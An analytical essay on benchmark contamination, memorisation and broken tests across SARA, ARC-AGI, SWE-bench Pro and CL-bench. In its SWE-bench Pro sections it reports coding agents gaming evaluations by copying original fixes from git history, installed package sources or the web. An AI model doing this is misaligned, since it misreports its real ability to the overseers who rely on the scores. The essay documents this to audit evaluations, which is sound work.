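Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, changed the numbers in the SARA statutes, such as dollar amounts and dates. They made the same changes in a version of the law written in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and ran it to get the new correct answers. They also changed the numbers in the cases, and tested models with the full statutes in the prompt. For some questions, the models had to judge whether a statement about a case was true, and for others they had to calculate the exact tax.

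| | Yes/no: original | Yes/no: new rules | Yes/no: new rules and cases | Exact tax: original | Exact tax: new rules | Exact tax: new rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 84% | 75% | 81% | 75% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 84% | 85% | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 81% | 84% | 42% | 49% | 32% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the original scores. They measured contamination by asking models to pick SARA's original wording from a list that also included paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4.1 scored 31% to 37%. This fits the yes-or-no results, where Gemini's accuracy fell sharply and GPT-4.1's did not.

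The yes-or-no scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5 by 11 points on them when both the rules and the cases were new, although GPT-5 calculated the exact tax more than twice as often. A model that can calculate a tax bill should also be able to tell whether a given figure is right. In the altered cases, the false statements gave amounts within about 1% to 5% of the correct ones, so they may have been harder to reject than the original false statements.

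The answer key may also have favoured the study's hybrid systems, in which a model translates each case into Prolog and a program then applies the rules. With GPT-5 as translator, a hybrid system scored 95% on all versions of the yes-or-no questions. However, the answer key was generated with the same Prolog rules. If those rules didn't match an altered statute, a model that read the statute correctly would lose marks and the hybrid system would not. The researchers checked the new rules by hand, but only some of the new cases.

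The exact-tax questions are better evidence, because a model is unlikely to guess the right amount. A model that recited answers memorised from SARA would be wrong wherever the new rules changed the tax. GPT-5's score fell by only 3 points, or about three questions, so it must have been calculating most answers from the supplied rules. The gap is small for this model and this kind of change, but Claude Opus 4, an older model, lost 19 points.

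### Counterfactual tasks and ARC-AGI

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 kinds of task. They called the altered versions counterfactual, because each describes a world in which a familiar convention is different. For example, 15 + 16 is 31 in ordinary arithmetic but 32 in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and a chessboard on which knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. The researchers added simpler questions to check that models had understood the changed convention.

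GPT-4 and the other models often did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual versions. This suggests they relied partly on procedures learned for the usual conditions. They may still have had some general ability to reason, since most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. These models are now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

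The ARC-AGI tests require a model to work out rules for itself. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In the third version, the model must learn unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that, as of 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 score was the highest by any model at that date, although ARC Prize ran that test only at a lower reasoning setting than it used for the other two scores, because the testing window was short.

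### General ability or practice with the new form

A high score on a test of unfamiliar tasks can mean that models have become better at handling new tasks in general, or that this kind of task is no longer new to them. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, so developers have had years to train models on its published puzzles and on imitations of them. Developers can train models on the format even when the test puzzles are secret, and this training can raise scores on unseen questions, as it did in the murder-mystery experiment.

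Opus 5's score could have dropped from 90.4% to 30.2% because practice explained much of the earlier success, or because learning a game over many moves is harder than solving a grid puzzle. The tasks differ in both respects, so the scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Practice with the benchmark can't explain GPT-5.4's improvement in the esoteric languages, because the same model produced both the low and the high scores. The model must already have had the ability and needed tools to use it. Training may still have taught it the successful strategy, since programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck are a popular hobby project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't inspect the models' training data.

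Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems in the same languages every six months from November 2026. A high score on these could still come from practice with the languages, because a developer could train a model on thousands of other Brainfuck programs. A better test would use a language invented after the model's training cutoff, along with a version of that language in familiar notation that is equally hard to program in. If a model did equally well in both, practice with the new language could not explain its score.

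## Open-source and private code in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has tasks from both open-source projects and private company code. Companies write most of their software in common languages such as Java and Python, so a model working on private code has been trained on the language but not on the program. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets of tasks could show how much its performance depends on having been trained on the code.

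### A coding task and its tests

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) gives an example from Open Library, a project that aims to have a web page for every book. Its import program fetches missing details from Amazon, and the task is to add Google Books as another source. The agent receives the whole codebase from before the project's developers made this change, a description of the problem and a list of requirements. For instance, if Google Books returns more than one match, the program must log a warning and save nothing. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, then submits a patch, a set of changes to the files.

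Two groups of tests grade the patch. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and check whether the patch adds the feature. "Pass-to-pass" tests already pass on the original code and check that the patch broke nothing. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. The project's developers wrote the tests to check their own version of the change, so a correct patch that implements the change differently can fail.

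### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

An older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks of this kind from open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because of such tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the agent had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name failed.

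The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the fix and its line numbers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

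The two problems make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the project can pass a test that requires a name the task doesn't state. The 59.4% amounts to 82 flawed tasks. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, in September 2026 with 97.0%, or 485 of 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 other tasks, it must also have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible. Some of those tasks may be fairer than the reviewers believed, but memorization of the original fixes is an obvious explanation for at least part of this result.

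### Public, held-out and private tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 1,865 tasks in three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Source of the code | Code on the open web? | Tasks published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Yes | No |
| Private | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | No | No |

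The public and held-out parts both use open-source code, but developers can practise only on the public tasks. A model that scores higher on the public part than on the held-out part has therefore probably overfitted to the published tasks. The held-out and private tasks are both unpublished, but the model could have seen the code used in the held-out part. If a model does better on the held-out part than on the private part, familiarity with open-source code is a likely reason.

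Suppose a model scores 60% on the public part, 52% on the held-out part and 45% on the private part. Of the 15-point gap between public and private, 8 points would come from overfitting and 7 from unfamiliar code. Without the held-out score, the whole gap could be due to either cause. The 7 points would also include any benefit from remembering particular fixes, because the original fixes to the held-out projects are public even though Scale's task descriptions are not.

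Outsiders can't make this calculation for any real model. Deng and colleagues reported no scores for the held-out set, which they said they were keeping for future checks on overfitting. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, states that held-out results will not appear on the public leaderboards.

It is also unclear how much of the public code was in models' training data. Scale chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. If the licences had kept all of the public code out of training data, it would be as unfamiliar to models as the private code, and comparing scores on the two would not show how familiarity affects performance. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified,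 and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. A small difference between a model's public and private scores could therefore mean that the model handles unfamiliar code well, or that little of the public code was in its training data.

### Four models in the same harness

Scale keeps a separate leaderboard for the private tasks, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)*. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, copied this leaderboard on 14 September 2026, and the private scores below come from that copy. The table includes only the four models that Scale ran on both sets with the same harness, mini-swe-agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing because only its public score is marked as a mini-swe-agent run.

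| Model | Public | Private | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for the luck of which tasks are in the set. The interval for a difference combines the two separate ones. For GPT-5.4 it is

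√(3.56² + 6.03²) = 7.0

so the drop is somewhere between about 9 and 23 points. The drops for both Meta models are also larger than chance would easily explain. Opus 4.6 may have lost 12 points or gained 2, so its result is compatible with no drop at all.

GPT-5.4's score fell 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6's from the public tasks to the private ones, with an interval of about ± 10. If the private tasks were simply harder, all four models might be expected to lose about the same amount, so this difference hints that unfamiliar code lowers some models' scores more than others'. The evidence is weak because it compares the largest of four drops with the smallest. GPT-5.4 leads Opus on the public tasks and is 3.7 points behind on the private ones, but that deficit is well within the margin of error.

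The intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat every task as independent. Deng and colleagues found that every model failed more than 90% of the tasks from some public projects, while certain models solved more than half the tasks from others. With only 11 public projects and 18 private codebases, a few unusually easy or hard ones could shift either score by several points.

In all of these tests, the agent had never seen the private codebase before but could open every file in it. The drops of 5 to 16 points therefore measure the effect of unfamiliar code, not of missing information, such as a company rule that isn't written down in the repository. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld the documentation for their invented libraries, the models met none of the requirements.

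### Runs with different limits

A model's public and private scores are comparable only if both runs use the same setup. For example, when SWE-bench Pro came out, Scale Labs reported that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, a drop of about 8 points. The public leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%. Subtracting the old private score from the new public one would give a drop of about 27 points, more than three times as large.

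Most of that increase comes from a change in the test conditions. The early public runs limited an agent to 50 turns (a turn is usually one command and its result) and $2 per task. The later run allowed 250 turns and had no spending limit. It also used GPT-5's high reasoning setting, whereas the 14.9% comes from the medium setting. Deng and colleagues also report early scores for the high setting of 25.9% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones, a drop of about 10 points.

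Scores can differ even when the stated limits are the same. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's project page, reports 36.3% for a GPT-5 run on the public tasks at the high setting, also with 250 turns and no spending limit. That is 5.5 points below the leaderboard's figure.

Morph's table of private scores has mismatched figures for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It lists Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones. Under the early limits, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public tasks, so the drop is 8.5 points rather than 34.

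The harness can also change which model comes out ahead. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, ran the public tasks in the Terminus-2 harness, which gives a model only a command line. The table compares the results in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* with Scale's and the developers' figures.

| Setup, public tasks | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, mini-swe-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% |
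| Developer's own figure | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% |

On the same public tasks, GPT-5.4 leads by 7 points in Scale's setup and trails by 6 in CAIS's. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, where it scored 54.7%. GPT-5.4 mini gained even more from the switch, rising from 38.3% to 50.7%. If a model's public and private scores came from different harnesses among these, the harness alone could produce a difference as large as most of those in the four-model comparison.

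Using mini-swe-agent for both sets removes much of this problem, though perhaps not all of it. Morph points out that Scale hasn't said which version of the harness produced each score.

### Broken tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public set). Software engineers, five per task, also reviewed the 286 and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The audit could have missed flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

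Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict or checked for things the description didn't mention. Others had misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks had tests so incomplete that an unfinished patch could pass.

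Broken tasks can raise scores as well as limit them. By the time of the audit, the best public score had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Incomplete tests would explain some of these passes, and a memorized or looked-up copy of the original fix would explain others.

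OpenAI audited only the public tasks, so nobody outside Scale knows how many private ones are broken. Suppose a model solves 80% of sound tasks and no broken ones. If 30% of the public tasks and 45% of the private ones were broken, it would score 56% on the public set and 44% on the private set, a 12-point drop even though it handles both kinds of code equally well.

Flawed tests could also lower private scores relative to public ones even if they were equally common in both sets. A model that remembers an open-source project may guess the function name that a hidden test requires, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with "edit_only", but it has no such memory of a startup's code. Part of the difference between public and private scores may come from knowing what the tests require, which has little to do with how well a model works in an unfamiliar codebase.

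SWE-bench Pro tries to prevent this by supplying the requirements and the names of any functions that the tests call. When Deng and colleagues left these out, GPT-5's public score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. This 17.5-point drop is larger than any of the four drops from public to private code. If Scale's staff wrote slightly less complete requirements for the private tasks, that could have lowered the private scores considerably.

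### Visible solutions and unequal difficulty

Some agents could find the answers to SWE-bench Pro tasks in the files they were given. The files for many tasks included the project's full history in git, a tool programmers use to record changes, and that history included changes made after the task's starting point. An agent could search the history for the original fix and copy it. CAIS collected records of agents doing this, then hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its own tests. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for the same reason.

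Morph describes a bug report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, exploited the history in 21% of 100 tasks. A separate audit by Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, flagged Opus 4.6, but not GPT-5.4, for copying. If Opus copied fixes more easily on the public tasks than on the private ones, its real drop is smaller than the measured 4.8 points, and the real difference between its drop and GPT-5.4's is larger than the measured one. Copying by Opus therefore can't explain why GPT-5.4 lost more.

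Hiding the git history doesn't stop an agent with internet access from looking up the fix. In July 2026 Scale Labs changed the data in *SWE Atlas*, a set of tests built on the same open-source projects, because newer models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up published fixes. When the models couldn't use git, they sometimes found the answer in the source files of installed packages. A startup's private code has no public copy to look up, so this kind of cheating raises scores only on the public code.

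The private tasks may also be harder or easier than the public ones. Deng and colleagues broke down results by programming language and size of change only for the public tasks. They found that success fell sharply as changes involved more files, so any model would score lower on a private set with slightly larger changes. The best evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop is that the four models' scores fell by different amounts, but this evidence is weak.

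The four-model comparison is fair evidence that private code lowers scores somewhat, but these problems make it hard to tell how much unfamiliarity contributes. The drops were also moderate, and Muse Spark 1.1 still solved about half of the private tasks.

### The September 2026 revision

Scale released a revised public set, SWE-bench Pro V2, on 22 September 2026. Morph reports that the new set has 642 checked tasks, 89 fewer than before, and that agents work on them without internet access. Each patch is then graded in a fresh copy of the software.

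Scale Labs now ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 99.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 99.2% and Fable 5.1 with 99.1%. On a harder subset, Opus 5 scores 98.0% and the other two each score 92.2%. Current models can evidently do almost all of this work when the tasks are sound and the code is open source. With scores this close to 100%, the public set hardly separates the leading models.

Scale Labs' overview of its leaderboards lists no private counterpart to V2, and Morph found no private score for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Comparing Opus 5's 99.4% with the highest private score, Muse Spark 1.1's 51.5%, would repeat the GPT-5 mistake on a larger scale, because the model, the harness and the tasks all differ. The current generation's drop on private code is unknown and could be 5 points or 40.

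### Newer tests on private code

Two companies have since tested current models on other private codebases, with very different results. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports on ten tasks, such as calculating taxes and migrating customers, from production code that the company licensed from other businesses. Fable 5.1 did best, with 38.8%. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task eight times, for 640 attempts in total. Repeated attempts make each task's score more precise, but ten tasks are still too few to represent private code in general.

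*Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, describes 65 tasks from the company's own code, nearly all from one repository of 43 million lines. The best agent, which used Opus 5, solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts, a more lenient measure than the usual single attempt. The agents also had guidance that Snowflake keeps in the repository for them. Snowflake makes the harness that solved the most tasks, so it has an interest in the comparison, but hidden tests from its engineers' original changes determined which patches passed.

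Neither test has a matching set of open-source tasks, so neither can show how much of a model's failure rate comes from unfamiliar code. Hiding some tasks doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark, used by the coding platform Replit, in which agents build 17 web products. Catasta released eight of the products and held out nine. All 17 imitate widely used software, so comparing results on the released and held-out products could reveal overfitting but not the effect of unfamiliar subject matter.

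Snowflake's results show how much difficulty can vary within one company's code. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes that involved only Java, but 55% on changes that involved both Java and C++. That 25-point difference within private code is larger than any of the four drops from public to private code.

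## New manuals, rules and specifications supplied in the prompt

Agents working on SWE-bench Pro have to search an unfamiliar codebase for the information they need. If a user puts the relevant manual, policy or specification in the prompt, the model only has to read and apply it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, call the ability to do this context learning and built a benchmark, CL-bench, to measure it.

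CL-bench has 500 contexts (the material supplied in the prompt) and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks, and tried to use material that was not in models' training data. They invented some of it, such as the laws and precedents of a fictional country, and altered some real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition or a technical specification. They also used niche or very recent documents, such as newly released product manuals, though some of these could have been in a model's training data. The average prompt is about 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000.

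Ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. To confirm that the tasks depended on the contexts, Dou and colleagues removed the context from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1 then solved only 0.9% of them.

### A drone delivery

One context is the documentation for software that controls a fictional company's delivery drones. The user wants a drone to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind, and demands that the model skip the safety checks by using "force_launch_override", a function that isn't in the documentation. The model has instructions to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented functions.

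Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the non-existent function. But its alternative left out the call "Safety_request_airspace", which the documentation requires, even though the model's explanation mentioned a related error code. It also did not enter the drone's number or the destination. The answer failed because it met only two of the task's four requirements.

A model can reject a made-up function after one look-up, but to write a compliant program it has to find every rule that applies to the flight, including rules the user didn't mention or would prefer to ignore.

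### All-or-nothing scoring

Each task's requirements, called rubrics, are yes-or-no questions about the answer, and the task counts as solved only if the answer passes all of them. In one task, GPT-5.2 correctly worked out the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but it failed because it didn't explain an assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position data. Many users would have been satisfied with that answer, whereas the drone program would be unusable without its safety call.

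Tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average, so a low solving rate can go with a high pass rate on individual rubrics. If a model passes each rubric with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of solving a task with 16.6 rubrics is p^16.6. GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% would then correspond to

p = 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.92

or about 92% of rubrics. This assumes that all rubrics are equally hard, that every task has the same number of them, and that an answer which fails one rubric is no more likely to fail another.

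In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 at a medium reasoning setting passed 76.0% of the rubrics but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. If the model passed each rubric independently at that rate, it would solve only about 1% of tasks with an average number of rubrics. Failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, probably because some tasks are much harder than others and because one misreading can cause the model to miss several requirements.

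Zhong and colleagues describe most failures as near-misses. *ContextGuard* (2026) likewise describes answers that follow the main line of reasoning but miss a few scattered requirements. GPT-5.1's results only partly support this. It passed an average of 71.9% of the rubrics per task. Since the tasks it solved count as 100%, it must have passed about 64% of the rubrics on the tasks it failed, so a typical failure missed roughly six requirements. It missed exactly one rubric on 281 tasks, about a fifth of its failures. If those tasks counted as solved, its score would rise from 22.6% to about 37%.

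Strict scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. GPT-5.1 graded all the answers in the original study, including its own. Two other models agreed with its judgements more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 graded answers found over 90% of the grades correct. But a grader that wrongly rejected 1% of rubrics at random would fail about 15% of perfect answers, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%.

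### Ignored and misused information

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type. An answer can contain several types of error, so each row of the table adds up to more than 100%.

| Share of failed answers | Context ignored | Context misused | Format error | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% | 1.2% |
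| Doubao 1.6 | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% | 0.3% |

The stronger models ignored relevant information less often, but when they failed, they misused it about as often as the weaker ones. Refusals were rare, and most were based on a false claim that the model lacked the necessary information. Format errors, such as breaking a rule about how to lay out a list, have little to do with new knowledge, because a model could make the same mistake when writing about a subject well covered in its training data.

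Models scored lower on tasks with longer contexts. Most solved about 25% to 35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens, but 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best at that length, solving 16.2%. Length may not be the only cause. The ten models averaged 11.8% on the category with the longest prompts on average, which requires them to find patterns in data or reason about simulated environments. Those tasks may be harder than applying written rules at any length.

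Giving a model more time to reason helped a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks at its low reasoning setting and 23.7% at its high one. Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on several kinds of task and did worse on others. The benefit tended to be larger with long contexts.

### Applying regulations and giving legal advice

Two groups of tasks in CL-bench involve law. In one, the context resembles a rulebook, and the model has to find the relevant provisions and apply them. In the other, the context describes a complicated situation, and the model has to identify the parties, weigh the evidence and reason from legal principles to a conclusion.

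Every model solved more than 29% of the regulation tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. All did substantially worse on legal advice, and for Qwen 3 Max the difference was more than 25 points. The regulation tasks belong to a category with slightly fewer rubrics per task (14.6 compared with 16.7), but under the independence formula that would explain only about 5 points. The prompts supplied the relevant law in both groups, so most of the difference probably comes from what the models had to do with it. A company that tests a model only on looking up its expense rules will learn little about how the model would handle an employee's grievance.

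### Why the score is not a gap

CL-bench measures how well models do on new material, but it has no familiar versions of its tasks for comparison. A familiar version of the drone task would use software that models know well, with equally long documentation and as many requirements. Without such versions, GPT-5.1's published score of 23.7% doesn't show how much worse it does on new material than on familiar material. The gap would be about 6 points if it solved 30% of the familiar versions, and about 66 points if it solved 90%.

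The benchmark has no human baseline either. Dou and colleagues explain that the specialists who wrote the tasks would be biased test-takers, while other people might lack the background to understand the material.

The drop from 23.7% to 0.9% when the context was removed shows that the models needed something in the prompt, but not that the subject was unfamiliar to them. For example, the physics in the electron task is in ordinary textbooks, but even someone who knew it couldn't calculate the angle without the measurements.

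Other experiments suggest that new knowledge alone doesn't necessarily lead to scores this low. Models usually met every requirement once Mohammadi and colleagues supplied the documentation for their invented libraries, and GPT-5 calculated exact tax almost as accurately under Kordjamshidi and colleagues' altered rules as under the originals. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but much of CL-bench's difficulty may come from having to satisfy many scattered requirements at once, which could also be hard on a familiar subject.

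### Listing the requirements before answering

Zhong and colleagues tested twelve existing methods for helping a model use a long context. Some select or reorganise passages, while others have the model criticise its answer or check it against a list it writes itself. With GPT-5.1, the methods scored between 19.0% and 23.3%, compared with 22.55% for putting the whole context in the prompt.

All twelve scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, although the paper describes running the full benchmark. If the scores come from a sample of 300 tasks, the margin of error is nearly 5 points either way, so the results rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

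The researchers attribute these results to "local specifications", their term for rules in the context about what counts as a valid answer. For example, a user might ask a model to record anomalies in a stream of events, and the context might state that if a reserved event number is missing, the log must contain the exact words "Sequence_Gap_Warning". A model that notices the missing number but describes it in its own words still fails. About 77% of such specifications can't be inferred from the user's question, so a method that looks for passages related to the question can easily miss them.

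Few of these rubrics appear to test their writers' hidden preferences, as undocumented function names do in some coding benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the specification rubrics to the context or the task and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive. They had too little text to judge the rest.

In their own method, the model lists the requirements it finds in the context, writes an answer with that list in view, checks the answer against each item, and repairs any violations. The model has no access to the task's rubrics. The table shows the results.

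| Model | Whole context in the prompt | With the four-step method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.1% | 19.4% |

The list accounts for most of the improvement. GPT-5.1 scored 26.1% with only the list, without checking or repair. With a list from a different task, its score fell to 19.8%, so the benefit doesn't come just from having a longer prompt. The model also received sample lists from other tasks, which could have taught it what this benchmark's graders look for. Without those samples, the four-step method still scored 26.7%.

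These results are good evidence that writing out the requirements helps, but weaker evidence that specifications are the main obstacle. In the ordinary test, GPT-5.1 passed 76.7% of the specification rubrics and 73.4% of the content rubrics, so specifications were no harder on average. They account for many of the failures partly because they make up at least 55% of all rubrics. Listing a requirement also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. GPT-5.1's own list covered 83% of the rubrics it still missed with the new method.

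Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a related approach in *Compile, Don't Memorize*. Their system turns the context into a structured set of rules and writes small programs that check a draft against some of them. It raised Kimi K2.5's score from 15.4% to 21.4%, but raised the score of Qwen3-Next, the smallest of the four models, only from 11.9% to 12.4%. All four models did worse on tasks that involve finding patterns in data or working within a simulation, perhaps because much of what matters in those tasks is not written down as a rule.

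The system used almost three times as many tokens per task as an ordinary prompt. The same study tested an existing method that has models practise on the context and write down useful skills. That method used about 16 times as many tokens and barely changed Kimi's score.

### Everyday records and images

The documents in CL-bench are mostly organised for a reader. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same Tencent and Fudan group, uses messier material, such as group chats, personal notes and workout logs. Ten models solved 13.8% of its 405 tasks on average. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% with the context and 1.7% without it.

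Scores here also depend heavily on the all-or-nothing rule. GPT-5.4 would score about 77% if passing 60% of the rubrics were enough. It misused the context in 80% of its failures and made format errors in only 13%. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person who had set up a chat channel for the team's senior member, although someone else made the final decisions. It then misread who reported to whom.

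Context length had no consistent effect on models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 did best on the longest contexts, solving 23.1% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens. The decline in CL-bench therefore does not hold for long prompts in general.

*CLBench-V* (2026) extends the idea to images. It combines existing public benchmarks with new material, so not all of its tasks are new to models. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 on the 3,443 items, but *CLBench-V* also finds that the choice of grading model noticeably changes the scores.

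### Later models and training on altered documents

*Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) gives CL-bench scores for several newer models as of late September 2026. The last two rows of the table show a small model before and after the team trained it to use documents.

| Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 17.3% |
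| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, before training | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, after training | 24.6% | 13.8% |

The highest score is only 4 points above GPT-5.1's original result, but the comparison leaves out the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't show what the strongest models can do. Hy4-preview comes from Tencent, which helped create the benchmark. CL-bench has also been public since February 2026, and newer models may have trained on it. Dou and colleagues tested only GPT-5.1 without the contexts, so their result doesn't rule out such training for later models.

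To train the small model, the AllSpark team collected 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and internet standards. Such texts may already be in models' training data, so the team had a language model change their names and numbers and reorder their lists. In one check, a model answered every question about a well-known technical standard correctly without being given the document. After the team rewrote the standard, the model scored almost zero without the new version, because what it had learned in training no longer matched the text.

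The team then generated questions and rubrics about the altered documents and had a stronger model answer each question with and without the document. They kept a question only if the answer passed at least 60% of the rubrics with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two rates differed by at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed this check at first. The 30% allowance is needed because a model can pass some rubrics, such as those about format or tone, without the document.

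Some of the small model's 10.9-point gain may come from practice with the form of the test. The training documents covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject types, and the last stage of training used the benchmark's grading instructions. But the model also improved on CL-bench Life, whose material is quite different, and its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 57.7% to 69.3%. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions that a model must answer from stored knowledge, barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.4%.

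## Retrieval, fine-tuning and other ways to supply proprietary knowledge

CL-bench puts the right document in the prompt. In a company, someone first has to get the document, or its contents, to the model.

Suppose an engineer asks how much a certain type of pump may vibrate. A public standard allows 4.5 millimetres per second, but her company's own standard, which it has never shared externally, allows only 2.8. (Both figures are illustrative.) A model that relies on stored knowledge has no access to the internal limit, so it will probably give the public one. The error is hard to notice because 4.5 is the correct limit under the public standard.

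Tests of industrial knowledge may not reveal this problem. In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 43,282 questions about seven industries from public standards, papers and textbooks. Reviewers removed 745 questions that a model could answer only with the source document, because these test retrieval rather than knowledge of the field. Removing them makes sense for a test of general engineering knowledge, but it excludes questions like the engineer's.

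### How retrieval finds the clause

A retrieval system converts the company's documents to text in advance, cuts the text into short passages and computes an embedding for each one. When the engineer asks her question, the system embeds it, picks perhaps ten passages with similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. If one of them contains the clause, the model can answer 2.8 and cite the clause.

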